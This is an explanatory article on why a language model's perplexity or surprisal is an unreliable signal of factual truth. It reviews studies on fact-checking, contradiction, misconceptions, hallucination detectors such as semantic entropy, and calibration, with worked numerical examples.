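| Beyonce is one of the most famous singers in the world. | yes | 23.03 |
| Chicago is one of the cities in the United States. | yes | 43.92 |
| Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases. | yes | 96.74 |
| Washing hands helps the spread of diseases. | no | 201.10 |
| All dogs speak English fluently. | no | 328.23 |
| 5G network can spread diseases. | no | 826.70 |

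Any perplexity cut-off between 97 and 201 sorts these six sentences correctly, but they are illustrations rather than a test of the method. The true sentence about hand-washing has four times the perplexity of the one about Beyoncé, which is also true. The sentence about dogs is false, but almost nobody has a reason to write it, and it differs from the true hand-washing sentence in subject, grammar and length. So the gap between 96.74 and 328.23 can't all be due to falsehood. The two hand-washing sentences are a better comparison because they differ by only one word, and the false one has about 1 bit more surprisal per token. Some of that difference may still come from wording, since "prevents the spread of" is a stock phrase and "helps the spread of" is not.

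The main tests used 172 scientific claims about COVID-19, the same 340 political claims, and 6,666 claims from FEVER, a dataset that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 with a perplexity cut-off chosen using 50 examples.

| Claims | Always the commoner answer | Perplexity of the claim alone | Perplexity given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
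| Scientific, COVID-19 | 58.7% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Political, COVID-19 | 77.4% | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| FEVER | 50.0% | 56.7% | 73.7% |

Evidence helped most on FEVER, where it added 17 percentage points. On the political claims the method was again less accurate than calling everything unsupported. (It did better on macro F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight, with 59.9 against 43.6.)

GPT-2's perplexity separated myths from facts fairly well on the scientific claims without evidence (73.4%), which is surprising because its training data contained nothing about COVID-19. General medical knowledge may explain some of this. Style is another likely cause, because health authorities state facts in the careful prose common on the web, while the myths mention bleach, goose fat and mustard patches.

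Lee and colleagues labelled a claim "unsupported" if the evidence either refuted it or was insufficient, and half of the unsupported FEVER claims had insufficient evidence. A good score on this test therefore means that perplexity detects missing support, which is not the same as falsehood.

They also tested negation by adding an opposite version of every scientific claim, such as "5g does not help covid-19 spread", with the opposite label. The perplexities of a claim and its opposite differed by 122 on average, but not reliably in the right direction. With two labelled examples, adding the opposite claims lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 from 66.8% to 53.0%, where chance is 50%.

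### Surprisal and contradiction

More recent models handle negation better in conversation, but their surprisals still have trouble with it. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each test item was a pair of sentences, a premise and a statement, and the task was to detect whether the statement contradicted the premise. They presented the pairs in three ways:

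- the statement alone;
- the premise followed directly by the statement;
- a causal frame, "Since [premise], therefore [statement]".

They then averaged the surprisal of the statement's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and called the pair a contradiction if the average was above a cut-off. They set the cut-off for each model on 1,000 pairs from SNLI, a collection of sentences based on photo captions, and used it unchanged on everything else. Half of the pairs in each test were contradictions. The table shows the results for the causal frame, which were the steadiest.

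| Test | Example of a contradiction | Pairs | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | "A child climbing a rock." / "An old woman sits on a rock." | 1,000 | 61.5% to 64.3% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | "Daniel is in the bathroom." / "Daniel is in the bedroom." | 120 | 54.2% to 72.5% |
| Facts from Wikidata | "The capital of Malta is Valletta." / "The capital of Malta is Brasília." | 300 | 83% to 100% |

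The near-perfect results on Wikidata facts are less impressive than they look, because in the pairs without a contradiction the statement is an exact copy of the premise, and the model only has to repeat "Valletta" after reading it. SNLI is closer to ordinary language, and surprisal was right a little over 60% of the time on it. When Shi and colleagues used SNLI's natural mix, in which about 31% of pairs are contradictions, the best model reached 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for always answering "no contradiction".

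Shi and colleagues examined Llama's errors on the simple stories. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", "kitchen" had the third-lowest surprisal, although it contradicts the premise. The same model answered correctly when they asked it directly whether the two sentences conflicted. After "John is not in the kitchen", "kitchen" again had the third-lowest surprisal in the statement that John is in the kitchen, even in the causal frame. Shi and colleagues suggest that models favour words that are common in training and words that have just appeared. This matches the ibuprofen mistake from 2020, when the evidence contained the right words but negated them.

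### When the premise is false

Shi and colleagues also show what happens when the model reads something untrue first.

| Text before the word | Word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Malta is | Brasília | 18.1 |
| The capital of Malta is | Valletta | 0.16 |
| The capital of Malta is Brasília. The capital of Malta is | Valletta | 2.5 |
| Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore the capital of Malta is | Valletta | 12.8 |

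With no premise, the pattern is what the argument predicts, since the false answer is very surprising and the true one hardly at all. The false premise makes the true answer more surprising, and the causal frame makes it much more so. (The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms. Whichever it is, the probability of "Valletta" drops from at least 85% to less than one in 7,000.)

The high surprisal reflects a real contradiction between "Valletta" and the previous sentence, but it wrongly suggests that the claim is false. A fact-checker who supplied bad evidence would get high scores for true claims in the same way.

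To test this more widely, Shi and colleagues swapped the premise and the statement in the dataset of capitals, so that the scored sentence was always true and the premise was false in half the pairs. Accuracy fell for all three presentations. It had to fall when the statement was scored alone, because the statement was now the same whether or not the pair was a contradiction. The causal frame held up best, apparently because it makes a model rely more on the premise and less on what it learned in training, which is useful when the premise is reliable but harmful when it isn't.

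### A new truth and an error

Two sentences about mathematics show the problem without any trick in the prompt:

- "The Riemann hypothesis was proved in 2026."
- "P versus NP was settled in 2026."

The first is true. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's users certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran four checks, including one with a second, independently written proof checker, and found no errors (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

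The second is false. P versus NP asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a major related result that is easy to mistake for an answer. It was a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, which means that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT has a faster algorithm than most researchers thought possible. But Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm works for puzzles of this type and not for NP problems in general. Its running time also grows faster than any power of the puzzle's size, and a proof that P equals NP would need an algorithm whose running time doesn't. Popular AI (2026) also concludes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result would not establish that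 P equals NP. Nobody has proved that they differ either, so the question is still open.

Now suppose the scoring model finished training before these events. Almost all its training text about either problem described the problem as famous and unsolved, so the model has no strong basis for assigning one sentence a higher probability than the other. The table gives invented surprisals for each whole sentence, depending on the preceding text.

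| Text in the prompt | Riemann hypothesis proved (true) | P versus NP settled (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| The Lean communities' statement | 4 bits | 24 bits |
| A forged announcement about P versus NP | 25 bits | 4 bits |

When the model is given the genuine statement, the false sentence has higher perplexity than the true one, but the forgery reverses the order. The score depends on the document, so someone has to judge separately whether the document is reliable.

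Truth depends on the world, while the score depends only on the text and the model. "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" was true on 19 November 2026 and false two days later, but a model that finished training in the summer would give it the same perplexity on both dates. If the checkers had found a fatal gap in the proof, that wouldn't have changed the score either. One of the true claims in Lee and colleagues' 2020 data, with a perplexity of 8.4, states that there is currently no vaccine for COVID-19. The label has long been out of date, and the perplexity under their model would still be 8.4. (They warn in the later paper that some labels may have changed.)

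Plausibility is also some evidence of truth. A good model gives low probability to things that rarely happen, so high-perplexity sentences should be false more often than low-perplexity ones, which is probably why these tests usually beat chance. But how much a high score means for one claim depends on how common false claims are in its source. Suppose a cut-off flags 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, which is roughly how well these methods do. Among the Politifact claims, 77% of which were false, 89% of the flagged claims would be false. In a newspaper where 5% of claims are false, only 11% of the flagged claims would be false. The rest would be true, and many of them would presumably be news.

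Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that obscure facts cause the same difficulty as new ones. When they built a dataset of true and false statements, they discarded true ones whose perplexity was high compared with the alternatives, because they assumed the model didn't know them. In the earlier tests, the same kind of score counted as a sign that a statement was false.

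They also criticise datasets whose false statements were made by random substitution, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Such statements are so implausible that they are easy to detect. The Wikidata tests also used random substitution, which is another reason to discount their near-perfect scores.

### Two probabilities instead of one

Two numbers together might separate an unsupported truth from an error, even if one can't. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tried this on summaries that BART, a language model from 2019, wrote of BBC articles. They looked at the entities in the summaries, meaning names, places, dates and numbers. They call an entity hallucinated if a reader couldn't infer it from the article, even if it is true. For instance, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker",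 and the summary correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

Cao and colleagues and three graduate students labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries, looking up those that the article didn't support.

| Label | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
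| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

About half of the material that BART added was true. A detector that flagged everything absent from the source would wrongly flag all of this true material.

For each entity e, they computed two probabilities:

prior(e) = P(e | the rest of the summary)

posterior(e) = P(e | the rest of the summary, the article)

The prior and posterior probabilities both come from models that fill in a blank using the words on either side. For the posterior, Cao and colleagues trained a version of BART on pairs of articles and summaries, with one entity blanked out of each summary. The logarithm of posterior/prior is close to the pointwise mutual information between the entity and the article, although the two probabilities come from different models.

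The starting assumption was that the article gives no extra support to an error, so the two probabilities should be close. Invented numbers show why the difference between them isn't enough.

| Entity in a summary | Prior | Posterior | Bits saved by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number that the article gives | 0.01 | 0.95 | 6.6 |
| "Jean-Claude", before "Juncker" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| A wrong name for a café | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |
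| The café's right name, missing from the article and the training data | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |

The article barely raises the probability of "Jean-Claude" because the model could already predict the name. The posterior, which is the probability given the article, is high for the name and low for the wrong café, so it distinguishes the two cases. In Cao and colleagues' data, false entities clustered where both the prior and the posterior were low, while supported entities and true additions mostly had a high posterior.

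The formulas don't give a decision boundary, so Cao and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its inputs were the prior, the posterior and whether the entity appears in the article. It gives a new entity the majority label of the 20 labelled entities with the most similar inputs. They tested it against two rules adapted from earlier work, using entities held out from the classifier's examples.

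| Method of deciding whether an entity is true | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False if it isn't in the article | 81.3% | 74.2 |
| False if it isn't in the article and the prior exceeds the posterior | 84.5% | 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.0% | 81.8 |

About 85% of the entities were true, so the rule that compares the two probabilities did no better than calling every entity true. The classifier did better by around 6 points. It was weaker on the hardest category, false additions. When it sorted entities into supported, true additions and false additions, it caught 56% of the false additions, and 29% of the entities it labeled as false additions were not. Across whole summaries, its scores correlated with people's judgments of factual accuracy at 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on another, which was better than the other automatic measures but still weak.

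Removing the posterior lowered macro F1 from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1. Most of the information was therefore in the posterior, a single conditional surprisal measured on the entity instead of the whole sentence. Measuring at the entity may matter as much as using two probabilities, because it leaves out the surprisal of the surrounding prose.

Cao and colleagues also used the classifier to train a summarising model, penalising entities that the classifier labelled false. With a moderate penalty, the share of entities labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but these labels came from the same classifier used in training. Scores on two independent measures of faithfulness to the article rose much less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

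### Why labels and evidence remain necessary

The posterior for a true addition can be high only if the model learned the fact somewhere. Cao and colleagues checked this by training a second model on summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* instead of the BBC. Many true additions that had a high posterior under the BBC model had a very low one under the second model. Where the gap was large, the entity appeared on average 2.19 times in related BBC training articles and 0.77 times in related CNN and *Daily Mail* ones. The same true name can therefore look like a fact or an error depending on which news the model was trained on.

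The last two rows of the café table matter most for novelty. The wrong name and the right but unknown name have identical numbers, so a classifier that uses only these numbers can't tell them apart. The labels have the same problem, because annotators labelled an entity as not factual if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. A true statement that was new to the world would therefore have counted as an error.

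Detectors that predict truth from a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities also need labels for training. Servedio and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment of this type with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The detector was about 83% accurate on statements with randomly substituted errors, and 77% on a harder set with plausible errors, even after training on similar examples. They then had the model answer trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right about half the time. On these answers, which are closer to what a user would want checked, the detector's accuracy averaged about 59%.

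## Low perplexity in false text

A true statement can have high perplexity because it is new or obscure. False text can also have low perplexity, which is more dangerous for anyone who takes a low score as a sign of accuracy. This happens for at least three reasons. People repeat some falsehoods so often that models learn to give them high probability. A model's own mistakes tend to have low perplexity under that model, because it wrote them by choosing probable tokens. And an average over many tokens can hide the high surprise of the one token that makes a text false.

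### Misconceptions are probable text

The proverb "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false, since lightning hits tall buildings repeatedly. After the first six words, a scoring model might give "twice" a probability of 0.95, which is a surprisal of 0.07 bits. A correct sentence about lightning would probably have higher perplexity because the truth has no stock wording. Articles that debunk the proverb usually quote it, which makes it even more probable.

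TruthfulQA, a set of test questions from 2022, collects misconceptions of this kind from the web. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, ran it on 16 open models. They measured the perplexity of each answer option when it followed the question, and counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. They repeated the test with small changes to the prompt to see which answers were stable. The table compares four of the models on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

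| Model | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: answer changed with the prompt | Med-HALT: correct | Med-HALT: answer changed with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Most of the errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same whatever the prompt, as expected if the models had learned the misconceptions. On Med-HALT the models mostly seemed to be guessing. The comparison is slightly uneven because Ganesh and colleagues only reordered the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA, but reordered the answer options for Med-HALT, which may affect a model's answers more. The best model in the table still preferred a false answer six times out of ten. It dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so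 the best models of 2026 may well do better.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether an answer's perplexity showed if it was correct. On TruthfulQA, average perplexity across the 16 models did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers (p = 0.90), but it did between stable and unstable ones (p < 0.001). They conclude that detection methods pick up consistency, not correctness. Their results support a slightly weaker claim. Across four detection scores and three datasets, 11 of the 12 tests separated stable answers from unstable ones, and 6 separated right answers from wrong ones, though none of those six was on TruthfulQA. Perplexity seems to help detect errors when the model's answers are unstable, but not when the model has learned something false.

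### Mistakes that look probable to the model that made them

If a program writes an answer by taking the most probable token at every step, each token has the lowest surprisal available at its position, whether or not the answer is true. If the same model then scores the answer, the perplexity measures how strongly the model favoured its choices over the alternatives. A guess among 365 equally likely dates would still have a high surprisal, about 8.5 bits, but a wrong answer that the model strongly favoured would have a low one.

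Confident wrong answers are common even on questions that a model usually gets right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put the same questions in other prompts with the same meaning, some of which led to wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty.

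Simhi and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, to check that the right answer was still available inside the model. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and less than 8% of the errors on questions it never got right. Methods for reducing hallucinations did worse on the confident errors than their average results suggested. The earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had reported the same weakness.

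### Perplexity against factual scores

Models with lower perplexity tend to be more truthful overall, but there are important exceptions. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) built a test called FACTOR. They took a sentence from a text, such as one stating that a judge became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and had an OpenAI model write three false versions, for example by changing 1985 to 1987. The model being tested then read the text up to that point and scored all four versions, passing if the true sentence had the lowest perplexity.

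Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model reached 58%, so in the other 42% of examples some false version had a lower perplexity than the truth. The false versions were deliberately plausible, because Muhlgay's team had discarded any to which a small GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability than the original. The test also seems hard for newer models. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, Llama 2 13B Chat reached about 50% and Llama 3 8B Instruct about 48%.

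Models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text mostly had higher FACTOR scores, but some pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Muhlgay and colleagues tested one such pair by giving each model the text up to the point where the true and false versions diverged and letting it write freely from there. People then judged whether the continuation got the fact right.

| | GPT-J 6B | OPT-66B |
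|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| FACTOR: true version had the lowest perplexity | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Free writing: true, where the text addressed the fact | 24.8% | 38.8% |

GPT-J does slightly better than OPT-66B on perplexity, by about 0.04 bits per token, but OPT-66B was more truthful on both of the other measures. More than half of the continuations didn't address the fact at all, and the last row excludes them. FACTOR also uses perplexity, but it compares sentences that differ in little but their truth, so most of the effects of subject and style cancel out. This makes it a better measure of truthfulness than average perplexity over Wikipedia.

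Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much and leak out later. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J 6B further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without this noise. Each version then wrote articles from their titles alone. A program split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the average share of supported claims.

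| Training on the articles | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without privacy noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| With moderate noise | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| With more noise | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the science topics, the model with moderate noise often had a lower average perplexity than the model without noise, but its articles were less accurate. Privacy researchers often judge their models by perplexity, but Ramesh and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for checking facts.

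The gap in accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points on the science topics, and on the AI topics the difference between moderate noise and none was not statistically significant. The program that checks claims is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. But five graduate students who rated a sample of the AI articles also found the model with noise less accurate. Among the better articles, they gave it an average veracity score of 0.43, against 0.51 for the model without noise.

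### One wrong digit among 200 tokens

A 200-token text with an average surprisal of 0.1 bits per token under a scoring model has a perplexity of 2^0.1, or 1.07. If one digit is changed so that the text gives the wrong year, and the wrong digit has a surprisal of 10 bits, the total surprisal is 199 × 0.1 + 10 = 29.9 bits. The mean is then 0.15 bits per token and the perplexity is 1.11.

The model gave the wrong digit a probability of about one in a thousand, which is as clear a warning as one could want from a single token, and the average almost erases it. A correct text with slightly less predictable wording, at 0.15 bits per token throughout, would have the same perplexity. The effect depends on length:

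| Length of the text | Perplexity without the error | Perplexity with one 10-bit error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| 200 tokens | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The fact-checking experiments of 2020 and 2021 largely avoided this problem because they scored short claims. The perplexity of a long report as a whole gives almost no information about any one figure in it.

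### A proof that long copies can go wrong unnoticed

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Petar Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns this observation into a theorem about copying. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s, then a stop symbol, and has to write the same string again. The theorem assumes four things:

- The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and keeps track of token positions in one of the usual ways.
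- It always writes the token that it finds most probable.
- There is an endless string of bits whose every opening stretch it copies correctly, and it gives each right bit a probability that stays clearly above one half.
- It never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

The proof relies on an earlier result that such models make almost identical predictions for two inputs of the same length if the inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions. Flipping one bit of a million-bit string that the model copies correctly changes only a millionth of the positions. Once the string is long enough, the change is too small to alter the model's choices, so the model writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

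Flipping one bit barely changes the perplexity of the correct answer. Every other token is about as probable as before. The flipped bit may add a lot of surprisal, but the amount is limited because no probability is zero, and averaging divides it by the length of the string. As the string grows, the perplexity of the string that the model gets wrong approaches that of the string it gets right. If the model is certain of every bit it copies correctly, both approach 1, the lowest possible value.

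For example, suppose a model copies a 1,000-bit string correctly, giving each bit a probability of 99%, and its predictions stay the same when one bit of the string is flipped. The correct copy of the original string has a perplexity of 1.010. The correct copy of the new string has a perplexity of 1.015, because the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 1%, which is a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The model's wrong copy of the new string has a lower perplexity, 1.010, because the model gave 99% to each of its bits.

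During training, an error that barely raises the loss creates very little pressure to correct it. Veličković and colleagues show that this pressure shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

The theorem doesn't specify how long "long enough" is in practice, so the paper also reports tests comparing strings of all 0s with the same strings with a 1 at the end, first on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and then on Gemma 3 4B. In both models, the predictions for the two strings became more alike as the strings got longer. The probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, and the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early, apparently after miscounting the 0s. A long row of 0s is also unusual text, and the tests don't measure how often anything similar happens in ordinary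 prose.

### When the less accurate model wins

Averaging isn't the whole problem, and Veličković and colleagues show this with a case that has nothing to average away. A model answers questions that have two possible answers. It is right a share *a* of the time, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*, its confidence. When it is right, the surprisal of the correct answer is −log₂ c, and when it is wrong, −log₂ (1 − c). So

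log₂ perplexity = −a log₂ c − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − c)

Here are some models to choose between.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 85% | 99% | 2.01 |
| 85% | 85% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 89.3% | 99% | 1.65 |

The model that is right 80% of the time has lower perplexity than the one that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence. Each mistake adds 6.6 bits to the overconfident model's total loss, which outweighs the benefit of being right more often. With 85% confidence, it would easily have beaten the 80% model. Too little confidence also raises perplexity, which is why the model that is right 90% of the time does worse than the one that is right 80% of the time.

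The first and last rows lie on what the paper calls an iso-perplexity curve, which connects all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same perplexity. A model that moves from 80% confidence to 99% has to raise its accuracy from 80% to more than 89.3% to lower its perplexity, and at 100% confidence it would have to be right every time.

Real models vary their confidence from question to question, so Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. The training strings had up to 16 bits. On new strings of that size, copies with lower perplexity were almost always more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The mismatch between perplexity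 and accuracy therefore seems most likely when a model handles inputs unlike its training data, which is also when people most need to know whether to trust it.

These curves compare models on questions whose answers are known, so they don't apply directly to scoring a single text with one model and no accuracy figure. But there too, surprisal can't be treated as evidence about truth without knowing how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For the model with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence, the favoured answers have a surprisal of only 0.014 bits, yet 15% of them are wrong. The answers it rejects have a surprisal of 6.6 bits, or a probability of about 1%, yet 15% of those are right.

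### Averaging only the tokens that matter

Perplexity may still work well enough if it leaves out irrelevant tokens. The evidence comes from models that read very long inputs. These models often have low perplexity on long texts, but *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that this may only show that they predict each token well from the words just before it.

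*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a task where a model has to find a number in a long list. Most tokens of the expected answer repeat the question's wording, which any model can predict. Perplexity on the number's tokens correlated strongly with the models' accuracy, but perplexity on the other tokens had almost no relation to it.

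Ordinary text doesn't come with its important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues find them with a strong reference model. It scores each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

1. The full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable as the short one does (a difference of 2 in natural logarithms).
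2. With the full text, its probability is at least 13.5% (a natural logarithm of −2).

The first condition is based on how many bits the context saves on each token. The second excludes tokens that stay hard to predict however much the model reads. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of the tokens gained enough from the full text to pass the first condition. A model's long-context perplexity, or LongPPL, is its perplexity on the key tokens alone. The table shows how each measure correlated with the scores of various models on three tests of long-context ability. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since models with lower perplexity should score better.

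| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by how much the long text helps | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only (LongPPL) | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Leaving out most of the text produced this very large improvement. The reference model can be fairly small (Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model), but using each model as its own reference failed.

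LongPPL has limits outside its intended use. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried two versions of it on short contexts with Gemma 3 4B and got rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that the measure becomes unstable for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, so it excludes those texts.

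Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL would probably avoid the smoothing effect in their theorem, because it averages over far fewer tokens. But LongPPL doesn't correct for misplaced confidence, which can mislead even on a single token.

It also wouldn't catch the wrong digit in the 200-token text. If the reference model gave the digit a surprisal of 10 bits, its probability would be far below 13.5%, and the second condition would drop it. Dropping such tokens makes sense for comparing models on texts assumed to be sound, but they are the ones to keep when checking the text itself.

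### Semantic entropy

Averaging is less of a problem when the text is a short answer, and that is the setting in which researchers have most often tested perplexity as a detector of hallucinations. A model answers a question, the program computes the perplexity of the answer under the same model, and a high value counts as a warning. The main rival is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It deals with the difficulty that one fact has many phrasings, in four steps:

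1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choices.
2. Use a language model to check which answers imply each other, and group those together.
3. Take each group's share of the answers as its probability.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose someone asks ten times when the museum's east wing reopened. The right answer is again 3 May.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
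|---|---|---|
| "3 May" five times, "May 3rd" three times, "the third of May" once, "in April" once | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Ten different dates | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| "In April" ten times | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Semantic entropy correctly treats the answers in the first row as mostly in agreement and flags the second row as guesswork. The third row is false but gets a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method covers only confabulations, which are hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. It therefore doesn't cover misconceptions, which are wrong but not arbitrary.

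According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for doctors, semantic entropy consistently beat measures based on token probabilities in the original experiments. It has done less well in later comparisons.

### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

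Any such figure depends on how one decides which answers were wrong. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so "the third of May" could count as an error if the reference is "3 May". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a language model judge with three people's verdicts on 200 answers, and the judge agreed with them much more closely. Switching from ROUGE to the judge changed some results drastically. For example, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral 7B on one set of questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

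Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, used a language model as judge from the start and tested ten models on eight sets of questions. The table shows figures from both papers, each averaged over the question sets. The figures from Villani and colleagues come from the two models they report in detail.

| Model and test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
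|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The same, with five example answers in the prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*: Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| The same, with five example answers in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Villani and colleagues: Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Villani and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Neither method is consistently better. Semantic entropy is clearly ahead for Mistral, but perplexity beat it on all eight question sets for GPT-4o-mini and needs only one answer, while semantic entropy needs several. Even with an AUROC of 0.75, a method scores the correct answer as more uncertain than the hallucination in a quarter of all pairs. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that answer length, which involves no probabilities, often detects hallucinations about as well as these methods.

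Villani and colleagues score an answer by combining the mean entropy of the model's predictions with the entropy at the single most uncertain token. In principle, this helps detect an error that an average would hide, such as one wrong digit among 200 tokens. The shape of the entropy distribution differed between false and correct answers in all 80 combinations of model and question set, even after they removed the difference in means. But the practical gain was small. Averaged over the eight question sets, the new score reached about 0.665 for Llama 3 8B, against 0.66 for perplexity, and about 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.67. They also calibrated the score on the same answers they tested it on. They add that no test of this kind can work when a model is confidently wrong, for example because its training data were wrong, and that their score performs worse on answers shorter than ten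 tokens.

Combining many signals works better than using one. On the benchmark used in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, while a classifier with 31 features, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers under rewording, reached 0.825 in its best run.

### Calibrated and still wrong

Calibration is worth having, but it doesn't stop a model from making false statements. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

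Suppose a model has no information about the date of the museum's reopening and gives each of 365 days an equal probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if the model has to name a date, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. Answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 90% have a surprisal of only 0.15 bits each, and one in ten is false. Calibration determines what share of answers are false at a given surprisal, but does not identify which ones.

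In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as errors in a yes-or-no classification. If a model can't distinguish an incorrect statement from a fact, ordinary statistical pressures during training are enough to make it sometimes produce the incorrect one.

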